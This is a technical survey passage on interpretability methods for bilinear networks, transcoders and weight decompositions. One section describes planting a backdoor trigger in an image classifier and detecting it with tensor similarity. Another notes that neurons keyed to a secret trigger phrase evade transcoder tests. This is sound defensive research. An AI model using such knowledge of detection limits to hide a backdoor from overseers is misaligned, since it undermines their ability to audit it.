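The tensor network for two bilinear layers is a tree. The second layer's tensor is at the root, and each of its two inputs connects to a copy of the first layer's tensor, so four copies of x enter at the bottom. A three-layer tree has seven tensors, but the copies within a layer are identical, so we store only one per layer.

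Contracting the tree upwards from a particular x is the same as running the network. We can also contract the tree without any input to compute properties of the full tensor. Suppose the first layer computes h = x_1² + x_2² and the second computes h². The full tensor has 16 entries, and four of them are 1, so its squared entries add up to 4. We can also find this from the first layer alone, because the table for h has two entries of 1, and 2 × 2 = 4. At width 512, the same shortcut needs a 512 × 512 table, about 262,000 entries, of overlaps between the first layer's outputs.

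Residual connections fit into this scheme. The update x + B(x), where B is a bilinear layer, adds a linear term to a quadratic one, and the constant 1 lets a single tensor hold both. But residual connections also make the number of kinds of term grow quickly with depth. After one layer, the stream contains two kinds, x and B_1(x). The second layer can pair each kind with itself or with the other, which adds three more. The total reaches 20 after three layers, 230 after four and about 359 million after six, even without attention.

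With a tensor network, some calculations on the whole polynomial therefore take little compute, but the polynomial still has many terms. In a comment under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, its author, Logan Riggs, says that this is why interpreting such a model by separating its terms by degree would fail.

### Reading a three-layer image classifier

Dooms and colleagues instead look for structure in the whole stack of layers. They trained networks of one to four bilinear layers, which they call χ-nets, on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from Google Street View.

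| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net accuracy | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network accuracy | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The bilinear networks were about two percentage points worse at every depth. Longer training sometimes improved the ReLU networks but not the bilinear ones.

To analyse the three-layer network, Dooms and colleagues use an algorithm called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation:

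1. Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that the tables for its outputs are perpendicular and have length 1. Move whatever this changes into the next layer, so that the network computes the same function.
2. Starting at the output, work back through the connections between layers. At each one, calculate how much every direction contributes to the size of the full tensor, and find the eigenvectors.
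3. Remove the directions that contribute least.

Looking at the whole stack matters because a layer can write strongly to a direction that later layers hardly use. Suppose a layer writes to two directions with strengths 10 and 1, and the next layer passes them on with weights 0.01 and 5. The first direction looks more important if we read only the first layer, but the network's output depends mostly on the second (0.1 against 5).

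Decomposing each layer separately suggested that the SVHN network used between 83 and 229 dimensions at each connection. With ODT, the estimate was between 2 and 13. Removing about 70% of the dimensions didn't lower accuracy, and removing about 90% lowered it only slightly.

In the decomposition, about 90% of the size of the first two layers' tensors came from multiplying by the constant 1, so these layers mostly add up simple patterns such as edges. The third layer does most of the multiplication between inputs. Because the first two layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the third layer's top eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels, and the resulting images look like digits. They also used the eigenvectors to explain single predictions. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the strongest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many negative features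 suppressed that answer, and the model narrowly predicted 3.

This is the best demonstration so far of reading several layers together, but it's an easy case. Two of the network's layers are almost linear and one is quadratic, so it resembles the single-layer classifiers that Pearce and colleagues had already decomposed. We don't know whether the images would be as clear if all three layers did substantial multiplication. ODT can also keep directions that real images seldom use, as can ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue. Its error guarantee covers the tensor, and Dooms and colleagues have not extended it to the loss.

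### Making attention bilinear

Ordinary attention turns its scores into proportions with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Neither step is a polynomial. Bilinear attention drops softmax, computes two scores for each pair of tokens and multiplies them. If x_t is the stream at the current token and x_s the stream at another, the head adds

(x_tᵀ Q_1ᵀ K_1 x_s)(x_tᵀ Q_2ᵀ K_2 x_s) W_OV x_s

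summed over the tokens s up to and including t. The current token appears twice and the other token three times, so the result has degree five.

With ordinary attention, we need the attention pattern from a specific prompt to calculate a connection between features on different tokens. With bilinear attention, the pattern is part of the polynomial, so every combination of two features on the current token and three on the other has a fixed coefficient, apart from the effect of position. If each token has 30 active features, one pair of tokens can have up to 30⁵ combinations, or about 24 million, so in practice researchers would look at the two scores and W_OV separately.

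Bilinear attention weights also can't be read as proportions, because they don't add up to 1 and can be negative. Scores of −2 and −3 give a weight of 6, while scores of −2 and 3 give −6.

Riggs compared softmax and bilinear attention in his language models of about 500 million parameters. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. That difference is small, but the bilinear attention models had 10% more parameters. His comparison also treated every training step as taking equally long, although softmax attention ran much faster because he had optimised code for it. He estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better.

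Bilinear attention could take less compute than softmax attention on long texts. Without softmax, the model can do the multiplications in an order that avoids building a table of all pairs of tokens. This saves compute when the number of tokens exceeds the square of the head's width, which is about 16,000 for a width of 128 (the post prints 1,600). But the square of the head's width also limits the rank of the attention pattern, which softmax doesn't, so bilinear attention starts to lose flexibility at the same length.

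Riggs measured the loss of these models but did not interpret their weights. The project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages [Project Proposal]* gives an early example of reading a bilinear transformer, trained on an invented language with known rules. In this language, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%, and these statistics are visible in the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices. Other rules skip over words, such as "beach … big" leading to "at". Two of the four skipping rules were easy to find as positive attention weights. The other two had negative attention weights, and worked because W_OV was also negative for them.

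In bilinear attention, reversing the signs of both an attention score and W_OV leaves the output unchanged, so you can't tell from the sign of only one of them whether a head promotes or suppresses a word. The language studied is far simpler than English, and the researchers knew which rules to look for.

### Normalisation

Rescaling the stream before each layer also means the network is no longer a polynomial with fixed coefficients. RMSNorm, a common method, divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size.

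In a realistic network, the scale of the input helps determine which terms dominate. For a single bilinear layer without constants, scale hardly matters, because doubling the input multiplies every output by four and leaves the output's direction unchanged. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* lists this scale invariance as an advantage of the whole architecture and says that a direction affects later components in the same ratios however much it grows. But residual connections break this rule. Doubling x turns x + B(x) into 2x + 4B(x), which doubles the layer's output B(x) relative to x. Constants have a similar effect.

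The experiments deal with normalisation in three ways:

- Dooms and colleagues divide by an average size measured over many training examples. After training, this is one fixed number per layer, which they fold into the neighbouring matrix. The algebra stays exact.
- Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues leave out normalisation between the layers of their small language model and rescale only once, just before the unembedding, by a number calculated from the first token's vector. This changes how confident the predictions are but not their order.
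- Riggs keeps RMSNorm, which he says can also be expressed as a tensor network, though he gives no derivation. He also normalises the queries and keys in attention, and acknowledges that this part doesn't fit the algebra.

Averaging over a batch is the cleanest solution, but the evidence for it comes from image classifiers with at most four layers. The 500-million-parameter models, which show that bilinear transformers can perform well, are not exact polynomials.

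### Comparing two networks from their weights

We can compute how similar two networks are without listing the polynomial's terms. Comparing their weight matrices directly is unreliable, since reordering the hidden units changes the matrices but not the function. Comparing their outputs avoids this problem, but the result depends on which inputs we choose.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine similarity of the two networks' full tensors:

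sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

For ⟨A, B⟩, they use the average product of the networks' outputs over all inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian. For a polynomial, this average follows exactly from the weights. If two bilinear layers without constants each have one output, with interaction matrices Q and R, it is

⟨A, B⟩ = 2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, x_1² and x_2² have a product of 1 and each has a squared length of 3, so their similarity is ⅓. They respond to different inputs but are both always positive.

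"Data-free" therefore means that the measure doesn't use a dataset. It still assumes a distribution, in which every direction is equally common.

For deeper networks, they work upwards from the input. G is a table of overlaps between the outputs of one network's layer and those of the other's, and starts as the identity matrix. With W, V and P as the weight matrices of a bilinear layer in networks a and b, the next table is

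P_a [(W_a G W_bᵀ) ⊙ (V_a G V_bᵀ) + (W_a G V_bᵀ) ⊙ (V_a G W_bᵀ)] P_bᵀ

The second product is there because swapping W and V doesn't change a layer. Summing the last table's diagonal gives ⟨A, B⟩, up to a constant that cancels in the similarity. The amount of computation grows in proportion to depth.

This shortcut accounts for swaps within each layer, but accounting for rearrangements across layers would require the full tensor. Suppose one network computes x_1x_2 in its first layer and squares it in the second, while another computes x_1² and x_2² and then multiplies them. Both output x_1²x_2², but the recursion gives them a similarity of 0 because x_1x_2 has no overlap with x_1² or x_2² in the first table. For deep networks, then, a low score doesn't show that two functions differ, although a score of 1 does show that they are the same up to a positive factor.

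The clearest use of the measure is detecting a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger is present. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued training a one-layer SVHN classifier on images, 10% of which had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. Afterwards, the diamond made the model answer 9 in 96% of cases, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They then compared versions of the model saved before and after the change. The table shows how much more similar two versions were when they came from the same period than when they came from different ones.

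| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The backdoor is hard to detect from outputs on clean images because it barely changes them. Tensor similarity detects it and identifies the correct digit without using the trigger. But the method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, and although it shows that the computation for 9 has changed, it doesn't identify the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they trace a change to the components responsible.

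In another SVHN experiment, they removed the digit 9 from the training data and later restored it. Similarity for the 9 output dropped and then recovered, while similarity for the other digits changed much less. In a network learning addition modulo 113, the weights kept reorganising after accuracy on new examples was already perfect.

They also compared 101 saved versions of a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided training into periods, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. This shows that the calculation works for a small transformer, but it doesn't identify which circuits formed in each period. Given the shortcut's limits, some of the boundaries could reflect only a change in how the model computes the same function.

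The Gaussian assumption also makes tensor similarity less accurate for some inputs. For eight of nine kinds of input, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs. For the ninth, in which one of the four numbers was always −10, the correlation fell to 0.61 because many weights no longer affected the answer. Interference weights could cause the same problem in a language model. Including behaviour on unusual inputs in the measure is useful for finding a backdoor but unhelpful for describing what a model normally does, so these two aims sometimes conflict.

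### Features with a shape

Describing a circuit requires features, which comparing whole networks doesn't supply. Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and colleagues developed in 2026, are one possible source. Their features are small interaction matrices. An ordinary SAE reconstructs an activation vector x, whereas a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x. A feature with matrix M has activation xᵀMx.

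The eigenvalues of M give the shape of the region where the feature is strongly active. If M has two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to 1, the activation is a² + b², where a and b are the projections of x onto the two eigenvectors. Inputs with the same activation then project onto a circle in the plane of those eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, the activation is a² − b², which is positive only when a is larger in magnitude than b. An SAE feature, by contrast, is active only on one side of a flat boundary.

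Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders on activations from the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Five dimensions were enough to describe most features when each could combine only a few directions from a shared list. Without that restriction, reconstruction was more accurate, but most features used nearly every dimension, so their shapes were no longer readable.

These autoencoders still need data. They learn from activations, and the weights show a feature's shape but not its meaning. Dooms and colleagues plotted activations on real text to find that one feature separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, although the spaces they covered agreed by over 90% when the penalties were similar. The researchers have not tested whether changing a feature changes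 the model's output.

The method's features are quadratic in the activations, so they can be combined algebraically with bilinear layers. If a bilinear layer produces the activations x, substituting its polynomial into xᵀMx gives the feature as an exact degree-four polynomial of the layer's input. An SAE's ReLU or TopK step would prevent this. Qwen 3.5 isn't a bilinear model, so its features can't be written as exact polynomials of earlier layers' inputs in this way.

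### How far researchers have taken it

The deepest network anyone in this work has read as a whole is the three-layer digit classifier, and two of its layers were almost linear. Pearce and colleagues analysed their language models, which have up to 16 bilinear layers, one layer at a time. For complete transformers, researchers have used the weights alone to recover known rules in an invented language and to locate changes during the training of a two-layer model.

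Compute and memory requirements explain only part of the gap. ODT's running time grows with the fourth power of the width and its memory use with the cube, but memory is usually the tighter limit. A width of 256 requires storing about 17 million numbers per layer. A width of 4,096 requires about 69 billion, which is demanding but possible on large machines. The recursion for tensor similarity works with the smaller weight matrices and should scale further.

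The harder problem is turning an exact polynomial into an explanation. Riggs, who has argued strongly for these architectures, says that he can't yet interpret even a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small. Few people have tried, and in the comments under his post he guesses that four or five work on this full time. Large bilinear transformers may have a compact structure that nobody has found, as the SVHN network did before ODT. But the algebra guarantees only that every coefficient can be calculated, and a six-layer model could still need millions of them.

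## Testing whether the replacement explains the original network

The virtual weights between transcoder features are exact for the transcoders, but they describe GPT-2 or Claude only if the transcoders compute the same things as the original layers, in roughly the same way. Researchers can test this by replacing one or all of the layers and comparing outputs, intervening on both networks, comparing derivatives, and running both networks on unfamiliar inputs.

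### Replacing one layer

If replacing one MLP layer with its transcoder adds little loss, or the two outputs match closely, that supports only the claim that the transcoder passes on most of what the layer normally passes on.

A replacement can reproduce a network well on average but poorly in some layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested cross-layer transcoders on a twelve-layer image model. One version reproduced at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. For a circuit that runs through layer 8, the lower figure is the relevant one.

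Averages can also hide large errors on rare tokens. If an MLP layer does something essential on one token in 10,000, and the transcoder adds 5 nats to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. The test can also understate the transcoder's errors because the other layers are unchanged and may compensate for them.

### Replacing every layer

When transcoders replace all the MLP layers at once, each one receives inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted. Ameisen and colleagues tested this full replacement on their 18-layer model. Their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. The model using this CLT predicted the same top next token as the original on 50% of prompts. CLTs with more features matched the original more often, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders or the model's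 own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

The 50% agreement figure comes only from prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, a filter meant to leave out easy words. Agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text. Comparing top tokens also ignores the size of an error. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny error can reverse them, while a large error that lowers the top probability from 0.75 to 0.35 may leave the ranking unchanged. KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares all the probabilities.

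A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives the 50% figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement. However, it used 50 prompts for each stage of the agent-memory process it studied, rather than varied text filtered for difficulty, so the higher figure doesn't show that transcoders have improved that much. Agreement also depends on whether researchers add the transcoders' errors back in, which makes it perfect by construction.

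*DifFRACT* replaced all 32 of the MLP layers it studied in an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, with transcoders and used no error correction. On a fixed set of 512 prompts, the altered model's images were qualitatively the same as the original's, though not identical, which is impressive with so many layers replaced at once. The paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but similar images alone don't establish that.

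If the whole-model test succeeds, the transcoder features and the original attention layers are enough to produce the behaviour, but the original model may still produce it in a different way.

Researchers can also train the replacement to pass this test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (matching each layer's output) from replacement (matching the whole model). It trains corrections to the layers jointly, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original's predictions. However, training on final outputs may let one layer make an error that a later layer undoes. The weights at both layers would then describe steps that the original network does not perform.

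*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) guards against this by also training on hidden states and adding a "bridging loss", which takes activations from partway through one model, runs them through the remaining layers of the other, and compares the final predictions. A twelve-layer model has 4,096 possible mixtures of original and replacement layers, and the bridging loss covers only those that switch once. But it still requires each model to produce activations that the other can use at every depth, which is more demanding than only matching final predictions.

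### Why error nodes make a graph exact on only one prompt

Because whole-model agreement is imperfect, circuit tracing usually adds each transcoder's error back in. For a prompt with input x₀ to a layer, the corrected output is

TC(x) + [MLP(x₀) − TC(x₀)]

The part in brackets is a constant, which the graph shows as an error node. At x = x₀, the two transcoder terms cancel and leave the original layer's output, however poorly the transcoder approximates that layer.

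For example, suppose the original layer computes the absolute value of x, and a poor transcoder computes ReLU(x), which is right for positive inputs and wrong for negative ones. At x = −2, the original gives 2 and the transcoder gives 0, so the error node adds 2. With that correction held fixed, the transcoder is exact at x = −2, but it gives 2 instead of 3 at x = −3. At x = 1, it gives 3 instead of 1, although it was right there without the correction.

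Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. They also fix attention patterns and normalisation at their values on the prompt. The corrected model's exact match with the original network on that prompt is therefore not evidence that the circuit works on other prompts.

Measuring how much of the graph depends on error nodes is more informative, and Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to do this. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces all the way back to the tokens. The scores for a sentence ending "available via telephone" were as follows.

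| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement scores differ widely, probably because losses accumulate along a path. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. Paths through per-layer transcoders tend to be longer. On another prompt, they averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the CLT.

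### Comparing the effects of interventions

In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside the original model and checks whether the effects match the circuit. Suppose that in the circuit, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. The researcher suppresses A in the original model and measures B, C and the word's probability.

Ameisen and colleagues note that with attention fixed, the effect on B is almost bound to confirm the direct connection, because the virtual weight already gives the effect of removing A's decoder vector. The effect on C is a more informative test, because the original model's own MLP layers have to turn the change in B into a change in C.

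To test the connections in their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The size of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, counting indirect paths. So the graphs are quite good at showing which features most affect which others.

The researchers also applied the same changes to the original model and to the error-corrected replacement, and compared how the internal activations responded. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared response unexplained even after the best possible rescaling. Over more layers, the direction of the replacement's response gradually became less accurate, and its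 size could become badly wrong.

The largest CLTs matched the original network's outputs best, but they responded to these changes slightly less faithfully than smaller CLTs did. This is some of the clearest evidence from a real model that matching outputs better doesn't guarantee matching the mechanism better. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their errors were smaller one layer after the change but grew slightly faster after that.

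Individual case studies look more successful than these averages, partly because the researchers have more choices. Ameisen and colleagues usually change groups of related features together, try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They often have to push features to negative multiples of their original activation. When the model completed the acronym "DAG", for example, suppressing the feature for saying "A" in the middle position had little effect at a strength of 1 but a visible one at 5. Such a result supports the direction of the connection but is much weaker evidence of how strong the connection is.

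Interventions can also miss mechanisms that are inactive on the chosen prompts. If the model has a second way to trigger C that is inactive on those prompts, suppressing A will make the circuit look complete.

### Matching outputs by a different computation

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) illustrates the problem by pointing out that two sorting algorithms can put every list in the right order while taking completely different steps. He argues that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transcoders. A transcoder describes a computation, and its description can be false even if every feature has a clear meaning and the error on ordinary data is small. Because an SAE describes only what a model's activations contain, an unusual choice of features may be inconvenient but needn't be false.

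Training a separate transcoder on each layer limits how far the replacement's computation can diverge from the original network's. If two sorting programs had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same program. But a single layer can still do enough computation for a transcoder to produce the right output by a different method than the layer uses.

Olah demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

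y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The layer needs two neurons for each input coordinate, and a transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds almost exactly this solution. When the training data also includes many copies of the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder often develops a "datapoint feature" that detects p and produces the layer's whole output for it. The original layer has no such feature, since it treats p the same way as any other input.

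The sparsity penalty favors the false solution because the correct solution needs three active features on p, while the datapoint feature needs only one. Repeating p strengthens this effect because the smaller penalty then applies to more of the data. When Olah varied the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a datapoint feature.

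A small example shows how such a transcoder can fit its training data and still be wrong. Consider only the first three inputs and give the transcoder these features:

D = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2), which writes (1, 1, 1)

F_1 = ReLU(x_1 − 0.6x_2 − 0.6x_3), which writes (1, 0, 0)

F_2 and F_3 have the same form for the second and third inputs.

| Input | Original output | Transcoder output | Active features |
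|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | F_1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | D |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | F_1 and F_2 |

If pairs of active inputs are rare in the training data, the third row hardly affects the average error. But someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that the original layer recognises the combination (1, 1, 1) and that each input partly suppresses the output for the others. The ordinary features also changed, because they had to stay off whenever D was on. Olah saw the same thing in his trained transcoder.

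Text used to train language models contains many repeated passages, such as licences and website notices. The original model may have memorised these passages too, in which case a datapoint feature would be correct. A researcher can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the original model or only the transcoder has memorised a passage.

The sparsity penalty also favors CLTs that diverge from the original network, because it depends on the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. One decoder vector of length 1 gives a joint length of 1, and adding a second of the same length for a later layer raises it only to 1.41. Activating a separate feature in the later layer would add another 1 to the penalty, ignoring the tanh. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes a later step's answer than when the CLT represents the later step.

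Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in. Per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph does not show this reinforcement. If the original model does use it, the simpler CLT graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

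### Matching derivatives

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example above, the original and the transcoder give the same output at (1, 1, 1), but their Jacobians are different:

| | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising x_1 by 0.1 | Only y_1 rises, by 0.1 | y_1, y_2 and y_3 all rise by 0.1 |
| Jacobian | 1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere | 1s everywhere |

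The squared differences between the Jacobians add up to 6, even though the output error is zero. Comparing Jacobians therefore detects the datapoint feature even on the one input it was built to fit.

Olah adds this difference to the training loss, a method he calls Jacobian matching:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating both tables in full would take an enormous amount of computation for a real layer, so he multiplies each by a random vector v and compares the results, which requires only modest extra computation. Averaged over suitable random vectors, the squared difference between J_MLP v and J_transcoder v equals the full penalty up to a constant.

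In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorisation feature, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. He also warns that a transcoder can match the Jacobian in an unintended way, through features with large weights and very negative biases. These features change the Jacobian but are barely active, so they hardly affect an L1 penalty. A tanh penalty, which is closer to counting active features, reduces the problem.

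A transcoder's Jacobian perhaps shouldn't match the original layer's perfectly. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones left over from superposition. A perfect match would force the transcoder to reproduce those nine, which researchers want to remove. Nobody yet has a clear rule for how close the match should be.

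Comparing derivatives on ordinary data can't detect parts of the original network that are inactive on that data. If a neuron fires only on a secret trigger phrase, its output and slope are both zero on all other text, so a transcoder that leaves the neuron out will match both there.

### Leaving the training distribution

To find such differences, researchers have to run the original network and its replacement on inputs unlike the transcoder's training data, such as unusual languages, scrambled text, or combinations of concepts that rarely occur together. The replacement has to run without error correction, which would automatically make its output match the original's on every new prompt.

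Researchers can use the circuit to choose good tests. In the absolute-value example, the weights imply that x_2 suppresses the output for x_1, so (1, 1, 0) is an obvious input to try, and that one trial is enough to reject the claim. For a language model, a researcher might look for two features that rarely occur together but should cancel each other according to the circuit. Correctly predicting an odd failure of the original model is more convincing evidence for a circuit than explaining many ordinary successes.

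Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training distribution could have learned a fundamentally different function from the original network's. They hope that broad training data and the need to match every layer reduce this risk, but they can't rule it out. On a scrambled request for malware in their study, error nodes replaced almost everything, which shows that a CLT can fail on unusual text.

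No finite set of inputs can establish whether the replacement explains the original network, because a hidden trigger may lie outside that set. Tensor similarity, a measure from Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, doesn't require sampling inputs, but it works only for bilinear networks. They think no practical measure of this kind is possible for ordinary networks.

### Training a second transcoder

Another check is to train a second transcoder from a different random starting point, pair features from the two transcoders that have similar encoder and decoder vectors, and compare the virtual weights between the pairs. A connection that appears in only one transcoder is more likely to come from its training run than from the original layer.

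The toy networks of Olah, Turner and Conerly give some support for this, since their useful weights matched across random starts and their interference weights didn't. But those networks were trained separately, whereas two transcoders of the same layer share a target and a dataset. If the data contain the same passage thousands of times, both transcoders may learn a false datapoint feature for it. Training them on different text, as well as from different seeds, makes the test stronger.

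Low agreement is also hard to interpret. One transcoder might have a single feature for surnames while another has separate features for Polish and English surnames, and both could be accurate. The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues often learned different features that covered nearly the same space. It is therefore better to compare two circuits' predictions than to count their matching features. The predictions could be, for example, which words should activate a feature and what should happen if that feature is suppressed.

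### Exact weights, but of which network?

Bilinear layers avoid most of these problems because there is no replacement to test, but researchers still have to test whether their interpretation of an eigenvector is right.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this to argue against learned replacements, which depend on a dataset and can reproduce activations with "approximate heuristics" instead of the true function. The absolute-value example shows this concern is real. However, researchers can fit a transcoder to a network already in use, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with GPT-2 small.

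Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B to bilinear layers with a small increase in loss. This doesn't show that the model's circuits stayed the same, so converting an existing model may not combine both advantages.

Several experiments could show whether the mechanisms survived:

- Put one converted layer back into the original model and one original layer into the converted model. If both mixtures work at every depth, the layers still represent information in compatible ways.
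- Suppress the same direction at the same layer in both models and compare the effects several layers later.
- Find a circuit in the original, such as the one for identifying the recipient in a sentence, and check whether the corresponding attention heads and MLP layers matter in the converted model.
- Repeat these comparisons with a copy of the original that received the same extra training but kept its gates. Any difference between that copy and the original is due to training in general, not to removing the gates.

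Pearce and colleagues trained such a copy to compare losses, so the control requires no new idea. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a converted language model. The closest result is Belrose and Rigg's test of their polynomial approximation on the original digit classifier, but that network had only one hidden layer.

A researcher could also train each bilinear layer to match the original layer's output instead of training the whole model to predict text. This would keep the steps in the right layers, but the bilinear layer would then be an imperfect replacement, like a transcoder, so all the tests for transcoders would apply to it.

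### Staying closer to the original weights

Other methods break up the original weight matrices directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix W as the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method, called SWD, chooses the nonzero entries so that AB reproduces W's output on a small sample of activations.

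Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and in several Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Using less than 1% of the data, SWD matched the loss of a transcoder trained on the same matrix. On every task they tried, including greater-than, SWD's circuits also needed fewer connections to reach the same performance.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to transcoders. The count of connections includes every nonzero entry in a unit's read and write vectors. A transcoder feature for the GPT-2 matrix can have 3,840 of these, while SWD units are sparse by design. Fewer entries also don't necessarily make a unit easier to understand, because a single coordinate of the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning. More importantly, transcoders are meant to describe computation across the MLP's nonlinearity, and the main experiment doesn't test this because it uses a single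 weight matrix, which is linear. SWD leaves the nonlinearity in place, and connections that pass through it still depend on the input.

Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against its own replacement rather than against the original model. They reduce the problem by comparing only replacements whose losses differ by at most 0.001, but replacements with equal loss can still use different mechanisms. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Training the remaining nonzero weights on 16 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. As with a converted bilinear model, we can't tell from the lower loss whether training restored the original computation or found another one.

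SWD can also work without data, by making AB as close as possible to W. With three quarters of the entries removed, this version had a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used activations. But the version that used activations predicted text better when the factors were very sparse. Without data, the method treats every direction as equally important, including those the model never uses, but using data makes the result less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

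*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits a weight matrix into components that each read one direction and write another. A component is used only when a matching feature in the model's activations is active. The paper compares this method, ASPD, with a transcoder adapted to single matrices and with VPD, an earlier method for decomposing weights. The interpretability score in the table is how often a language model picked out the one example that didn't belong to a component, where guessing would give 0.20. The editing score is how specifically removing components from the weights changed a chosen feature, relative to removing random components.

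| Model and measure | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, interpretability | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, interpretability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 8B, interpretability | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small, editing | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, editing | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, editing | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD and the transcoder each do better than the other on some measures, and both do much better than VPD. But Cao and colleagues ran the competing VPD method themselves, on one matrix per model, whereas VPD's developers had demonstrated it on a four-layer model. The editing scores on Qwen differ widely only after they are divided by the random baseline. Before that, they were 0.053 for ASPD and 0.050 for the transcoder, so the edits were about equally specific. In both cases, the chosen feature changed only about a twentieth as much as the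 others.

This work's main strength is that the researchers can edit the original weights. They decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small and found components for the known circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence. One attention head in that circuit helps later heads avoid the name that appears twice. Removing one pair of components from the head's query and key matrices strongly suppressed its attention to the repeated name. This edit tests the original model directly rather than a replacement. However, the decomposition uses data to learn when each component is active, and some components were too general, such as one for any token after a name rather than a token after "John".

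Another approach is to train a new model whose weights are mostly zero and connect it to the ordinary dense model. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers and found much smaller circuits in them than in dense models. Yan and colleagues report that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Like a bilinear model, a weight-sparse model is easier to read than the dense one but is a different network from it.

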